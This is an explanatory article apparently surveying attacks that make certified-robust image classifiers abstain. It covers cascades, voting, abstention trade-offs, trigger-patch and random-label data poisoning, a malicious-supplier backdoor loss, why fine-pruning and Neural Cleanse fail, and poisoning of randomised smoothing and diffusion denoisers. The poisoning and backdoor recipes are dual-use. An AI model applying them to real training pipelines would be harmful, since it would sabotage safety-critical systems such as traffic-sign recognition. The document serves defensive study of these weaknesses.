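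The first row also gives an idea of how much abstention an input-only attack can force on a single model. The attack succeeded on 85.5 per cent of all test images. The best single model had correctly certified all but 4.5 per cent, so the attack succeeded on images it had certified in at least 81 per cent of the test set. Wong and colleagues trained later models on the examples that earlier ones could not certify, so the best model probably comes first. If so, the attack must have removed its certificate on all of those images, because the cascade would otherwise have returned its correct answer. A system using that model alone would then abstain on at most 4.5 per cent of clean images, and on at least 81 per cent under attack. These figures are for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, twice the largest distance in the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues.

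Mangal, Wang and colleagues propose voting as a sound way to combine certified models. The class with the most votes wins, and the ensemble issues a certificate only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

Within ε, only the uncertified models can change their votes, so the winner stays ahead even if they all switch to the same rival. In an invented example, three models are each certified and correct on 50 of 100 images, and two of the three succeed on each of the first 75, so the ensemble certifies those 75. Researchers found such gains hard to achieve on realistic data. Voting also does little to prevent forced abstention in this example, because each of the 75 images has exactly two certified votes, and an attacker who removes one of them makes the ensemble abstain.

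A cascade can still offer a weaker guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) analyses cascades in which each model, given a changed version of x, either abstains or returns the class that it gives x itself. A model can then give a wrong answer under attack only if it already misclassifies x. The designer can keep the overall probability of a wrong answer under attack below a chosen level by choosing how many models to use and how accurate each must be. This bounds the average error over many inputs but doesn't certify the answer for any single input.

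### What abstention buys and costs

An operator who abstains more often gives fewer wrong answers under attack and fewer useful answers without one. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that this holds however the operator chooses the inputs to abstain on. They consider two classes and a classifier with a fixed boundary, and define two errors:

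nominal error = share of clean inputs that the system misclassifies or abstains on;
adversarial error = share of attacked inputs that the system misclassifies without abstaining.

The proof compares a region of abstention with a larger one that contains it. Enlarging the region raises the nominal error, because clean inputs in the added part that the system used to classify correctly now count as errors. It also lowers the adversarial error, because attacked inputs there that the system used to misclassify no longer count. Both changes are strict as long as such inputs occur in the added part. A system that always abstains has no adversarial error and the largest possible nominal error.

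This doesn't contradict the claim that accuracy and robustness can coexist when classes are well separated. That claim concerns the best classifier anyone could train, whereas Al Makdah and colleagues keep the classifier's boundary fixed and vary only when it abstains. For inputs that are single numbers, they also show that an abstention region is best only if widening it slightly reduces adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error at every edge.

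The adversarial error does not include the damage from a degradation attack. Al Makdah and colleagues chose not to penalise abstention on attacked inputs because abstaining avoids a wrong answer, and they acknowledge that other definitions are possible. To see the effect of this choice, suppose the two classes are equally common, and one class's clean inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other's from −4 to 0. The attacker moves every input by 1 towards the other class, and the system abstains on everything between −a and a.

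| a | Nominal error | Adversarial error | Abstention rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 50% |

The last row is the exact certifier with ε = 1. The attack achieves nothing against it as measured by the two errors, but doubles the abstention rate from 25 to 50 per cent. Under attack, the wider region adds two abstentions for each wrong answer it prevents. In this example, widening the region therefore helps against the attack only if an abstention is less than half as harmful as a wrong answer.

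### How a planted trigger differs

An attacker can remove certificates from most of a model's inputs either by changing the inputs or by planting a trigger. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), another version of the study by Lorenz and colleagues, reports this effect for triggers. The two attacks differ more in what the attacker needs than in this effect.

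An input-only attacker has to work out a separate change for each input. On the number line, moving 1.5 down by 0.9 forces abstention, but the same move takes an input at −1.5 further from the boundary. Computing each change takes little time. The cascade attack took about 3.6 seconds for 32 MNIST images on one graphics card, or roughly a tenth of a second each, although using the real certifier in the search raised this to about eight seconds each. But the attacker needs the model, or a good copy of it, to compute the gradients. Mangal and colleagues mention the objection that attacks within a fixed distance also assume complete control over the model's input. Someone who uploads a file has that control, but someone who tampers with a road sign doesn't, because the camera and the light also affect every pixel.

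A poisoner needs access to the training data or the training process, but can then use the same trigger on any input without further computation. Certifying clean inputs out to 2ε doesn't stop a trigger that changes the input by more than 2ε, and the white patch changes it by much more.

An input-only attacker doesn't have to stay within ε either. Someone who only wants to fill a review queue doesn't need a backdoor, because they could submit images halfway between two classes, which a sound certifier should reject. A trigger is more useful when the input must otherwise stay normal, as with a road sign that drivers can still read or an app that still works, or when other people unknowingly submit inputs that contain it.

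## Poisoning experiments on certifiers that compute bounds

Lorenz and colleagues tested planted triggers on small image classifiers, using certifiers that compute bounds on the class scores. They designed a direct attack for a supplier who trains the model and an indirect attack for an outsider who can only add training data. Both attacks have three aims:

1. The model should classify clean images as accurately as an unpoisoned one.
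2. It should earn certificates on clean images just as often, because buyers of safety-critical models test for this.
3. Certification should fail on images with the trigger.

The attack doesn't aim to preserve accuracy on triggered images, and in most of the experiments that accuracy collapsed. This makes the results harder to interpret, because an abstention does less harm if the model's answer would have been wrong anyway.

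The study first appeared as a preprint in 2021 and was published as a workshop paper in November 2023. The results below come from the preprint, except for one claim from the workshop paper's abstract.

### The direct attack: training the bounds to overlap

A supplier can choose the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. The direct attack minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

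total loss = α × L_nat + β × L_rob + γ × L_bckd.

L_nat is the cross-entropy on clean images, which is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability. L_rob comes from CROWN-IBP, a training method that combines interval bounds with CROWN's linear bounds. It is low when the correct class still has the highest score even if every score takes its worst value within the bounds. An honest developer training a certifiable model would also use these two losses, so the attacker can take good values for α and β from earlier research.

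L_bckd is new. For a triggered image whose correct class is y, it is

L_bckd = max(0, m),

where m is the smallest value, over all rival classes i, of (lower bound on the score for y) − (upper bound on the score for i). If m is positive, the certifier can prove that y wins. Training therefore pushes m down until it reaches zero and the proof fails.

In the earlier example with three classes, the score for class 1 could fall no lower than 2.1 and its nearest rival could rise no higher than 1.8. If class 1 is correct, m is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3, and so is the loss. If training lowers the first bound to 1.2, m falls to −0.6 and the loss to zero. The floor at zero stops training from lowering the loss indefinitely by making m more negative. With this floor, L_bckd reaches zero quickly, so the attacker can set γ high without harming the other two aims. Lorenz and colleagues also found that the backdoor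 generalised better to new images when they computed L_bckd for a distance of ε/2 instead of ε.

The formula considers only certificates for the correct class. If the model firmly classifies a triggered seven as a one, m is negative and the loss is zero, but the certifier may well approve the answer "one". The attacker can prevent this by adding a fourth loss, the cross-entropy on triggered images with their correct labels. The model is then trained to classify these images correctly but still fail certification.

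### The indirect attack: random labels

An outsider can't choose the loss, but the victim's own training already pursues the first two aims. The outsider only has to supply data for the third:

1. Take some clean images.
2. Paste the white patch into the corner of each.
3. Give each one a label drawn at random, with every class equally likely.
4. Add them to the training data.

In their main experiments, Lorenz and colleagues added one poisoned image for every hundred clean ones. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so they added 600, about 540 of them with a wrong label. The attacker doesn't need to know the model, the certifier or the training method.

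In an ordinary backdoor attack, every poisoned image gets the same wrong label. The network learns to give that class a high score when it sees the patch, and a certifier may then approve the wrong answer. Random labels prevent the network from associating the patch with any one class.

The cross-entropy for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the image's label. If the label is equally likely to be any of K classes, and nothing in the image indicates which, the expected loss is

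−(1/K) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K).

This is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. A network computes its probabilities from its scores in such a way that the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Equal probabilities therefore mean a gap of zero. With ten classes, and the nine losing classes equally likely, the gap shrinks like this:

| Probability of the top class | Probability of each other class | Gap between the scores |
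|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 6.8 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 8.9% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |

If the certifier's bounds allow the gap to shrink by 1 within ε, it will approve the first two predictions and reject the others.

In practice, random labels don't reduce the gap to zero, because the network still learns to recognise digits from the clean images and the patch leaves nearly all of each digit visible. After poisoning, networks with ordinary training still classified 29 per cent of triggered digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A network might also memorise some of the random labels. Its scores would then have to change steeply between similar images with different labels, which widens the bounds and also makes certification fail.

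### Results on handwritten digits

For MNIST, Lorenz and colleagues used a network with four fully connected layers and trained it in three ways. Natural training includes nothing to make the network robust. Adversarial training gives equal weight to clean images and copies altered by an attack. Provable training uses CROWN-IBP. They trained separate models for each ε and certified the whole test set, with and without the patch, using auto_LiRPA, which computes CROWN-style linear bounds.

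The patch had almost no effect on unpoisoned models. With natural training and ε = 0.02, for example, 87.5 per cent of clean images and 88.3 per cent of triggered ones were certified. Any large drop in a poisoned model must therefore come from the poisoning, not from the patch alone. The table gives the share of images certified in the indirect attack.

| Training | Model and images | ε = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
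|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | unpoisoned, triggered | 96.9% | 88.3% | 58.3% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| | poisoned, clean | 97.0% | 86.6% | 46.8% | 13.7% | 1.5% |
| | poisoned, triggered | 53.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | unpoisoned, triggered | 97.7% | 92.3% | 70.6% | 33.8% | 10.3% |
| | poisoned, clean | 97.7% | 91.5% | 66.0% | 28.8% | 6.7% |
| | poisoned, triggered | 49.9% | 15.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
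| Provable | unpoisoned, triggered | 98.2% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| | poisoned, clean | 98.4% | 97.2% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| | poisoned, triggered | 49.2% | 33.8% | 45.9% | 84.7% | 93.6% |

With natural training and ε = 0.02, poisoning cut the certification rate on triggered images from 88.3 to 15.6 per cent. A system that certified at run time would abstain on 84 per cent of them instead of 12 per cent. The poisoned model's certification rate on clean images was still 86.6 per cent, less than a point below the unpoisoned model's. The largest fall in the table for clean images was about 6 points, and accuracy on them didn't fall. A developer would be unlikely to notice the poisoning without an unpoisoned model for comparison.

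The abstract of the published version, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, claims that poisoning 1 per cent of the training data can make a model unavailable for up to 100 per cent of inputs with the trigger. In the preprint, poisoning had this effect only with natural and adversarial training at ε = 0.04 and 0.05. Those models were hardly usable even without poisoning. At ε = 0.05, the naturally trained model could be certified on only 3.5 per cent of clean images without poisoning and 1.5 per cent with it, so it would abstain nearly all the time even without an attack. The adversarially trained model at ε = 0.02 better illustrates the risk to an operator, since it would abstain on 8.5 per cent of clean images and 84.3 per cent of triggered ones.

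Lorenz and colleagues also varied the amount of poison, again with natural training and ε = 0.02. Adding 0.5 per cent, or 300 images, cut certification on triggered images from 88.3 to 8.9 per cent. Adding 1 per cent cut it to 3.5 per cent, and larger amounts made little further difference.

The 3.5 per cent and the table's 15.6 per cent seem to describe the same setting, but the preprint doesn't explain why they differ. Training involves chance, so two runs can end differently. The main results cover 35 combinations of training, attack and ε, for which Lorenz and colleagues say they trained 70 models, but they don't report how much the results varied between runs. Both figures are far below 88.3 per cent, so the attack clearly worked, but a difference of a few points between two entries in the table may be due to chance.

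### Traffic signs, a larger network and a second certifier

Lorenz and colleagues also ran a harder test on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains colour photographs of 43 kinds of sign in varying light. Their network had two convolutional layers, which detect the same local patterns across an image, followed by three fully connected layers. They again added 1 per cent of poisoned images.

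| Training | ε | Unpoisoned, clean | Poisoned, clean | Unpoisoned, triggered | Poisoned, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.005 | 46.7% | 38.4% | 47.3% | 13.1% |
| Natural | 0.010 | 18.7% | 11.0% | 19.3% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.005 | 62.5% | 56.4% | 63.1% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial | 0.010 | 40.1% | 32.0% | 40.5% | 9.3% |
| Provable | 0.005 | 83.2% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 40.8% |
| Provable | 0.010 | 73.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 32.2% |

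Both distances are tiny, with 0.01 equal to about two and a half brightness levels out of 255, but only provable training produced a model that could answer most clean images at both. A system built on the poisoned version would abstain on 18 per cent of clean signs and 59 per cent of triggered ones at 0.005, and on about 27 and 68 per cent at 0.01. The attack was weaker against the only models that an operator might deploy, but it still made them abstain on most triggered signs.

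Provable training reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, which is consistent with its design, since it prepares a model for altered inputs but assumes the training data hasn't been tampered with. *PECAN* (2023), which proposes a certified defence against backdoors, lists CROWN-IBP among the methods that can't protect against them for this reason.

These results don't show that a sticker would work on a real road. Lorenz and colleagues pasted the patch digitally into the upper left corner of every image, so it always covered the same pixels. The position, size and angle of a sticker on a real sign would change in the image as the car approached.

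Because their other models were small, Lorenz and colleagues also tested a network with six convolutional layers, which they trained adversarially with and without poison. At ε = 0.01, no images could be certified for either version. At 0.005, the certification rate was 20 per cent on clean images and 10 per cent on triggered ones, and at 0.003 it was 50 and 32 per cent. They conclude that the attack remains effective on larger models, and they see no inherent limit on model size because the attacker prepares the poison without reference to the model.

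Poisoning had a smaller measured effect on the larger network. With adversarial training at 0.005, certification on triggered signs fell to 17.5 per cent in the smaller network, less than a third of its unpoisoned level, but only to half the clean level in the larger one. A system built on the larger network would also abstain on half of all clean images even at the smallest distance, so an attacker has less left to disrupt. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this low certification rate on clean images to the certifiers, which become imprecise as networks grow.

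Lorenz and colleagues certified the MNIST models for ε = 0.02 again with DeepPoly to see whether the attack depends on the certifier. DeepPoly approved 15.9 per cent of triggered images with natural training, 15.8 per cent with adversarial training and 33.8 per cent with provable training, compared with 15.6, 15.7 and 33.8 per cent for the first certifier. The researchers take the agreement as a sign that the attack transfers between certifiers, but both certifiers compute much the same kind of linear bounds, so they should give similar results on any network. The researchers also think similar backdoors would probably work against randomised smoothing, but their experiments cover only bound-based certifiers.

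The experiments didn't include an exact certifier, so they don't show why certification failed on each triggered image. An exact certifier would have shown how often the model really classified a nearby image differently, and how often the bounds were just too loose to prove that it didn't. A more precise certifier, used as a fallback, could certify only the images where the bounds were too loose.

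### Withheld right answers and certified wrong ones

The outcome for a triggered image depends on both whether it is certified and whether the model's prediction is right, so the share of certified images alone doesn't measure the harm.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | the system gives a right answer | the system gives a wrong answer with a certificate |
| Not certified | the system withholds a right answer | the system withholds a wrong answer |

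The preprint reports accuracy and certification separately. It does not give the share of images in each cell, but the two figures limit what those shares can be.

With natural training at ε = 0.02, the poisoned model classified 29.3 per cent of triggered images correctly and 70.7 per cent wrongly, and 15.6 per cent of the images received certificates. Even if every certificate went to a wrong prediction, the system would withhold wrong predictions on at least 70.7 − 15.6 = 55.1 per cent of the images. It would withhold correct predictions on at most 29.3 per cent. Without the run-time check, the model would have answered every triggered image and been wrong on most of them. The certifier thus did much of what its designers wanted, and the remaining damage was the burden on the fallback. The operator still loses a model that would have classified about 98 per cent of these images correctly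 without the poisoning.

An attack on availability alone would remove the certificates and leave the predictions correct. The direct attack came close to this once Lorenz and colleagues added the fourth loss, for accuracy on triggered images. The accuracy figures below are averages over models trained for different values of ε.

| Direct attack on MNIST | Images | Accuracy | Certified at ε = 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
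|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three losses | clean | 98.6% | 98.1% | 96.3% | 94.4% |
| | triggered | 46.9% | 61.5% | 17.0% | 20.5% |
| Four losses | clean | 98.7% | 98.1% | 95.7% | 94.1% |
| | triggered | 98.6% | 95.7% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

With four losses and ε = 0.05, the model classified nearly all images with the trigger patch correctly, but the certifier approved none of them. A system using this model would answer 94 per cent of clean images and abstain on every image with the patch. This is the study's clearest demonstration that an attacker can take away a model's usefulness without making its predictions worse. However, the attack requires a malicious supplier, and Lorenz and colleagues didn't achieve the same result by adding poisoned data alone.

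The same attack barely worked at ε = 0.01, where 95.7 per cent of triggered images were still certified. To classify an image correctly, the network must score the right class above the others, and small changes to the image may not close that gap. The attack works only when ε is large enough for the bounds on the scores to overlap despite the gap. An operator who demands a stronger guarantee, and so a larger ε, therefore makes the attack easier for a malicious supplier.

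With only three losses, 20.5 per cent of triggered images were still certified at ε = 0.05. Closing the loophole in L_bckd reduced this to zero, as one would expect if many of the certificates had been for wrong classes.

Certified wrong answers were far more common when provable training used poisoned data. The bottom row of the earlier MNIST table shows certification on triggered images falling to 33.8 per cent at ε = 0.02, then rising to 93.6 per cent at ε = 0.05. Average accuracy on triggered images over the five models was only 8.8 per cent, so no single model's accuracy can exceed 44 per cent. Even if the model at ε = 0.05 reached 44 per cent, it gave certified wrong answers on at least 49 per cent of triggered images. If its accuracy was close to the average, the share was about 85 per cent.

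At ε = 0.05, the poisoning failed as an availability attack but succeeded as an integrity attack, which is worse than abstention for anyone relying on the answers. The system would abstain on 6.4 per cent of triggered images, against 5.2 per cent of clean ones, so an operator monitoring the abstention rate would see nothing unusual and the fallback would rarely be used.

Lorenz and colleagues suspect that provable training causes this by rewarding wide margins so strongly that the network learns to give triggered images an arbitrary label, whatever else they contain. An accuracy of 8.8 per cent is about what a model would score by giving every triggered image the same digit.

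This could happen even if random labels do shrink the gaps, because provable training also narrows the intervals, and does so more strongly as ε grows. A certifier that compares intervals approves a prediction when the gap between the midpoints of two scores exceeds the sum of their half-widths. A gap of 5 is therefore too small if the half-widths are 3 each, while a gap of 0.05 is enough if they are 0.01 each. If this explanation is right, the certified wrong answers would have low confidence, and an operator could make the system abstain on these images by also requiring a minimum confidence. The poisoning would then again be an attack on availability. The preprint doesn't report the models' confidence, so this remains a guess.

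All these certificates are valid, because the model gives the same wrong label to every image within ε of the triggered one. A malicious supplier may also be able to cause false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in the code that computed Lipschitz constants for a certifier by Leino and colleagues. Someone who chose a model's initial weights could exploit the bug to get certificates for predictions that weren't robust, even if the victim then trained the model for robustness. Developers can fix such a bug, but the fix would not prevent the certified wrong answers above, because those certificates were computed correctly.

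### Why three backdoor defences failed

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences on their backdoors. Researchers had designed all three for backdoors that force a chosen wrong label.

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images. The defender removes the least active neurons, then trains the network a little more on data known to be clean. The method's inventors pruned the last convolutional layer. The MNIST network has no convolutional layers, so Lorenz and colleagues pruned the second-to-last layer, which has 128 neurons. They used the poisoned model with natural training and ε = 0.02.

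| Neurons removed | Clean: accurate | Clean: certified | Triggered: accurate | Triggered: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 86.6% | 29.3% | 15.6% |
| 25% | 98.5% | 87.5% | 25.2% | 36.3% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 89.0% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| 75% | 97.8% | 90.8% | 63.6% | 38.0% |

Pruning reduced the damage but left most of it. With three quarters of the neurons removed, the system would still abstain on 62 per cent of triggered images, compared with 9 per cent of clean ones. That much pruning lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.6 points, so a defender could have pruned further.

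Light pruning may even have made things worse. Removing a quarter of the neurons more than doubled the share of triggered images that were certified, which a defender who looked only at certification would count as a success. But accuracy on all triggered images fell to 25.2 per cent, so at least 11 per cent of them must have received certified wrong answers.

Lorenz and colleagues don't explain why fine-pruning fell short. This backdoor may need few neurons of its own, because it only has to weaken the evidence for the right digit, whereas a backdoor with a target class has to produce strong evidence for that class. It could weaken the evidence through neurons that are also active on clean images. The extra training on clean images doesn't correct this directly, because none of them contains the patch.

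Neural Cleanse looks for the backdoor's trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image in a clean set to that class. In a model with an ordinary backdoor, the target class needs an unusually small change, because the trigger alone is enough. If nine classes each needed changes to about 100 pixels and a tenth needed only 16, the tenth would be the suspected target. The defender would then use the recovered pattern to remove the backdoor.

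On the model that Lorenz and colleagues tested, Neural Cleanse found no class that stood out. Random labels don't favour any class, so no class becomes easier to reach. The defender can't carry out the later steps of the defence, because they all need the pattern that the search failed to find. The search might succeed on the provably trained model at ε = 0.05 if that model does give nearly all triggered images the same label, because that label would in effect be a target class.

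Trojan network detection relies on the observation that backdoored networks contain neurons that react exceptionally strongly to certain patterns. It constructs an input that excites such neurons, measures how much each class score changes compared with a clean input, and flags the network as malicious if the change exceeds a threshold. Here the scores of all classes changed by similar amounts, so it flagged nothing.

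More recent defences can rest on the same assumption. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes an abnormal rise in the target class's score as the main effect of a backdoor. Its method builds on that effect, but the attack with random labels has no target class.

None of the three defences examines the training data, where the indirect attack is easiest to see. About nine in ten poisoned digits have the wrong label, as do about 98 per cent of poisoned traffic signs, which come in 43 kinds. All the poisoned images have a white square in the same corner. A person who looked through the images with suspicious labels would probably notice the pattern. Someone who buys a model compromised by the direct attack has no training data to check.

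A defender could also adapt Neural Cleanse to search for a small pattern that makes certification fail on many clean images, instead of one that makes the model assign them to a particular class. Lorenz and colleagues call for defences designed specifically for this kind of backdoor but don't test any.

### Follow-up research

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments as of October 2026, so the evidence that poisoned data can make bound-based certifiers abstain still comes mainly from one group's tests on two image datasets with one white patch.

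The closest later attack involves models without certificates. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed how an institution could lower its own model's confidence on chosen kinds of input and then deny people a service on the pretext of uncertainty. As in the direct attack, whoever trains the model makes it abstain, but here the attacker is the institution that runs the system.

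Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz have since worked on proving limits on what poisoned data can do to a model. *FullCert* (2024) covers changes to the training data and the input together, and *MIBP-Cert* (2025) bounds the effect of altered training data by solving an optimisation problem.

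## Poisoning experiments on randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a prediction by a vote among the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input, so results for certifiers that compute bounds may not carry over to it. Two groups have attacked smoothed classifiers through their training. Mehra and colleagues altered training images so that one class ended up with smaller certified radii. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor planted in a model that cleans the noisy copies before the vote. Abstention was not the main measurement in either study, so the figures need some conversion to show how often the damaged system would abstain.

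### From a smaller radius to an abstention

With two classes, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the winner's share of the vote. At a noise level σ of 0.25, a share of 99 per cent gives a radius of about 0.58, and 90 per cent gives about 0.32. A system that requires a radius of 0.5 would answer at 99 per cent and abstain at 90, although the same class wins easily both times. In general, a system that requires a radius r abstains whenever the winner's share is below Φ(r/σ):

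| Required radius | Share needed at σ = 0.25 | Share needed at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.87% | 93.3% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% |

At σ = 0.25 and a required radius of 0.5, an attacker can cause abstention by reducing a class's share of the noisy copies from 99% to 97%. More noise lowers the share the class needs to certify that radius, but also makes the images harder to classify.

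The two-class formula treats all the losing classes as a single rival. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that it never gives a larger radius than the full formula, which uses the actual runner-up. The difference matters if poison spreads the lost votes across several classes. If the winner has 90 per cent of the votes and nine other classes share the rest equally, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.45 instead of 0.32. A system that required 0.4 would then answer if it used the full formula but abstain if it used the two-class one.

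Cohen and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can also make plain smoothed prediction abstain by changing the input until the top two classes each get about half the votes. This can work even when the change is within the certified radius, because the certificate guarantees only that the same class stays ahead, not that its lead is large enough to detect.

### Poisoning a whole class

Mehra and colleagues gave their attacker this problem:

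choose u to minimise R(θ*), where θ* minimises L_robust(clean data + u).

Here u is the set of poisoned images, L_robust is the victim's training loss, and θ* is the model the victim would get by training on the clean and poisoned images together. R is that model's average certified radius on validation images from one class. Every poisoned image keeps its correct label and can differ from a real image of the class by at most 0.1 per pixel on MNIST or 0.03 on CIFAR-10, a difference that is hard to see.

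Each change to the poison changes the trained model, so an exact solution would need a full training run for every change. The attack approximates one instead:

1. Start with unaltered images from the target class.
2. Train a model for a few steps on the clean and poisoned data.
3. Estimate how a small change to each poisoned image would alter the trained model, and so the radii.
4. Change the images to shrink the radii, and pull back any change that exceeds the limit.
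5. Repeat, restarting the model from time to time so that the poison doesn't work on only one model.

Step 3 needs gradients, but a vote count changes in jumps and has none. The attack therefore replaces each copy's vote with the model's class probabilities for that copy.

Mehra and colleagues mainly targeted the digit 8 in MNIST and ships in CIFAR-10. They computed the poison using training batches in which a tenth of the images were poisoned, compared with the 1 per cent that Lorenz and colleagues added for their patch attack. They then trained new models from scratch by three methods. Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy images, MACER also rewards larger certified radii, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. The table gives the results at σ = 0.25, each averaged over five models. "Certified" here means a correct prediction with any radius above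 zero.

| Target class | Training | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned | Certified, clean data | Certified, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | Gaussian | 0.896 | 0.325 | 98.9% | 72.0% |
| | MACER | 0.915 | 0.431 | 99.6% | 79.8% |
| | SmoothAdv | 0.896 | 0.672 | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| Ships | Gaussian | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| | MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
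| | SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Mehra and colleagues report in summary that the poison reduces the average certified radius by more than 30 per cent. Across all fifteen combinations of data, training method and noise level, the reduction ranges from 25 to 89 per cent and is below 30 per cent in four. As a control, they overlaid faint images from other classes, with the same limit on the change to each pixel. This had little effect on the digits, and its effect on the ships was much smaller than the poison's, so most of the damage came from optimising the poison.

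The attacker has to design the poison for certified training. Poison built against ordinary training cut accuracy on ships from 92.7 to 0.4 per cent when the victim used ordinary training. When the victim used any of the three certified methods, the same poison lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. This test measured only the underlying classifier's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the poison shrank the certified radii.

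The attacker doesn't need to know which certified method the victim uses. Poison built against one method also reduced the radii of models trained with the others, and poison built against Gaussian augmentation, the simplest of the three, worked especially well. Poison computed on a 20-layer network also worked on networks with 56 and 110 layers. Penalising large weights, which can weaken other poisoning attacks, was a poor defence here because a strong penalty cut the average radius for the digit 8 from 1.48 to 0.85 even without poison.

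Mehra and colleagues analyse a simple case that shows why the radii shrink. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with one class centred on −2 and the other on 2. A linear classifier trained with squared error puts its boundary midway, at 0, and an input's certified radius is its distance from the boundary. The attacker shifts every training example of the first class away from the other class by 0.5, which moves the first class's centre to −2.5. The boundary moves to −0.25, and a clean input at −2 now has a radius of 1.75 instead of 2.

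Neural networks behaved similarly. Mehra and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the smoothed classifier's prediction. Poisoning reduced the average size of this change from 3.27 to 1.34 for the digit 8, and from 1.75 to 0.13 for ships, so the decision boundary itself had moved closer to the images. With an average of 0.13, no certifier could soundly approve a correct prediction at a radius of 0.5 for most of the ships.

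This attack has no trigger, so it affects ordinary images of ships, whoever submits them, and the attacker can't switch it on and off. The damage can show up in testing if the developer looks at each class separately. Certified accuracy on ships fell by 59 points with Gaussian training, but if the other nine classes were unaffected, the average over all ten would fall by only about 6.

The test images must also be clean. In the numerical example, a poisoned image held back for testing would lie at −2.5, which is 2.25 from the new boundary. A developer who split a poisoned collection into training and test data would therefore measure a larger radius than the class's radius of 2 before the attack.

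In a smaller experiment, Mehra and colleagues attacked five photographs of birds one at a time. For each, they altered the 500 most similar training images of birds, 1 per cent of the training set, by up to 0.06 per pixel. The average radius of the five fell from 0.63 to 0.26. A system that required a radius of 0.5 would answer at 0.63 but abstain at 0.26. The attacker has to know the target image before training, whereas a trigger works on images the attacker has never seen.

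### A backdoor in the defence itself

Smoothing usually needs a classifier trained to handle noise. An operator can avoid retraining by putting a diffusion model, which removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model cleans each noisy copy, and the classifier's label for each cleaned copy counts as a vote. Training a diffusion model takes a lot of computation (one took over two weeks on eight graphics cards), so operators have a reason to download one that somebody else has trained.

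Li and colleagues call their attack DIFF2. The attacker first uses a stand-in classifier to find a faint pattern that covers the whole image and causes misclassification when blended in at a weight of 5 per cent. The stand-in doesn't have to match the victim's classifier. An unmodified diffusion model largely cancels the pattern's effect, so the attacker fine-tunes one to restore patterned images as faithfully as clean ones. The fine-tuned model then removes the noise but keeps the pattern.

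Li and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius. They tested 500 images from each dataset and give σ as 0.5. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images and radius | Honest model, clean | Honest model, triggered | Backdoored model, clean | Backdoored model, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
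| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 61.4% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 48.3% | 46.7% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 28.8% | 27.4% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 1.0 | 17.3% | 16.6% | 15.4% | 4.7% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the gap between clean and triggered images was 51.1 points with the backdoored model and 1.6 points with the model without a backdoor. The backdoor is in the defence, which the operator installed only to make the system more robust, so inspecting the classifier would not reveal it.

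As with the white patch, certificates for clean images don't cover the trigger. The pattern can change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 0.05, so the total L2 distance can be as much as 2.8.

The results at radius 1.0 are odd. A prediction certified to 1.0 is also certified to 0.5, so certified accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues define it, can't rise with the radius for the same system and images. Yet on triggered images it roughly doubles, from 8.7 to 17.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 2.4 to 4.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger perturbation disrupts the trigger, but the radius is calculated from the votes and doesn't affect how much noise the system adds, which depends only on σ.

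Their explanation would work if they had used more noise for the rows at radius 1.0. Researchers often choose the best σ for each radius, as Cohen and colleagues did, but Li and colleagues state only one value. If σ, the model and the images were the same at both radii, certified accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 must have been at least 17.4 per cent, and the gap of 51.1 points would shrink to 42.4 or less. The backdoor clearly works either way, but the figures don't show that requiring a larger radius weakens it.

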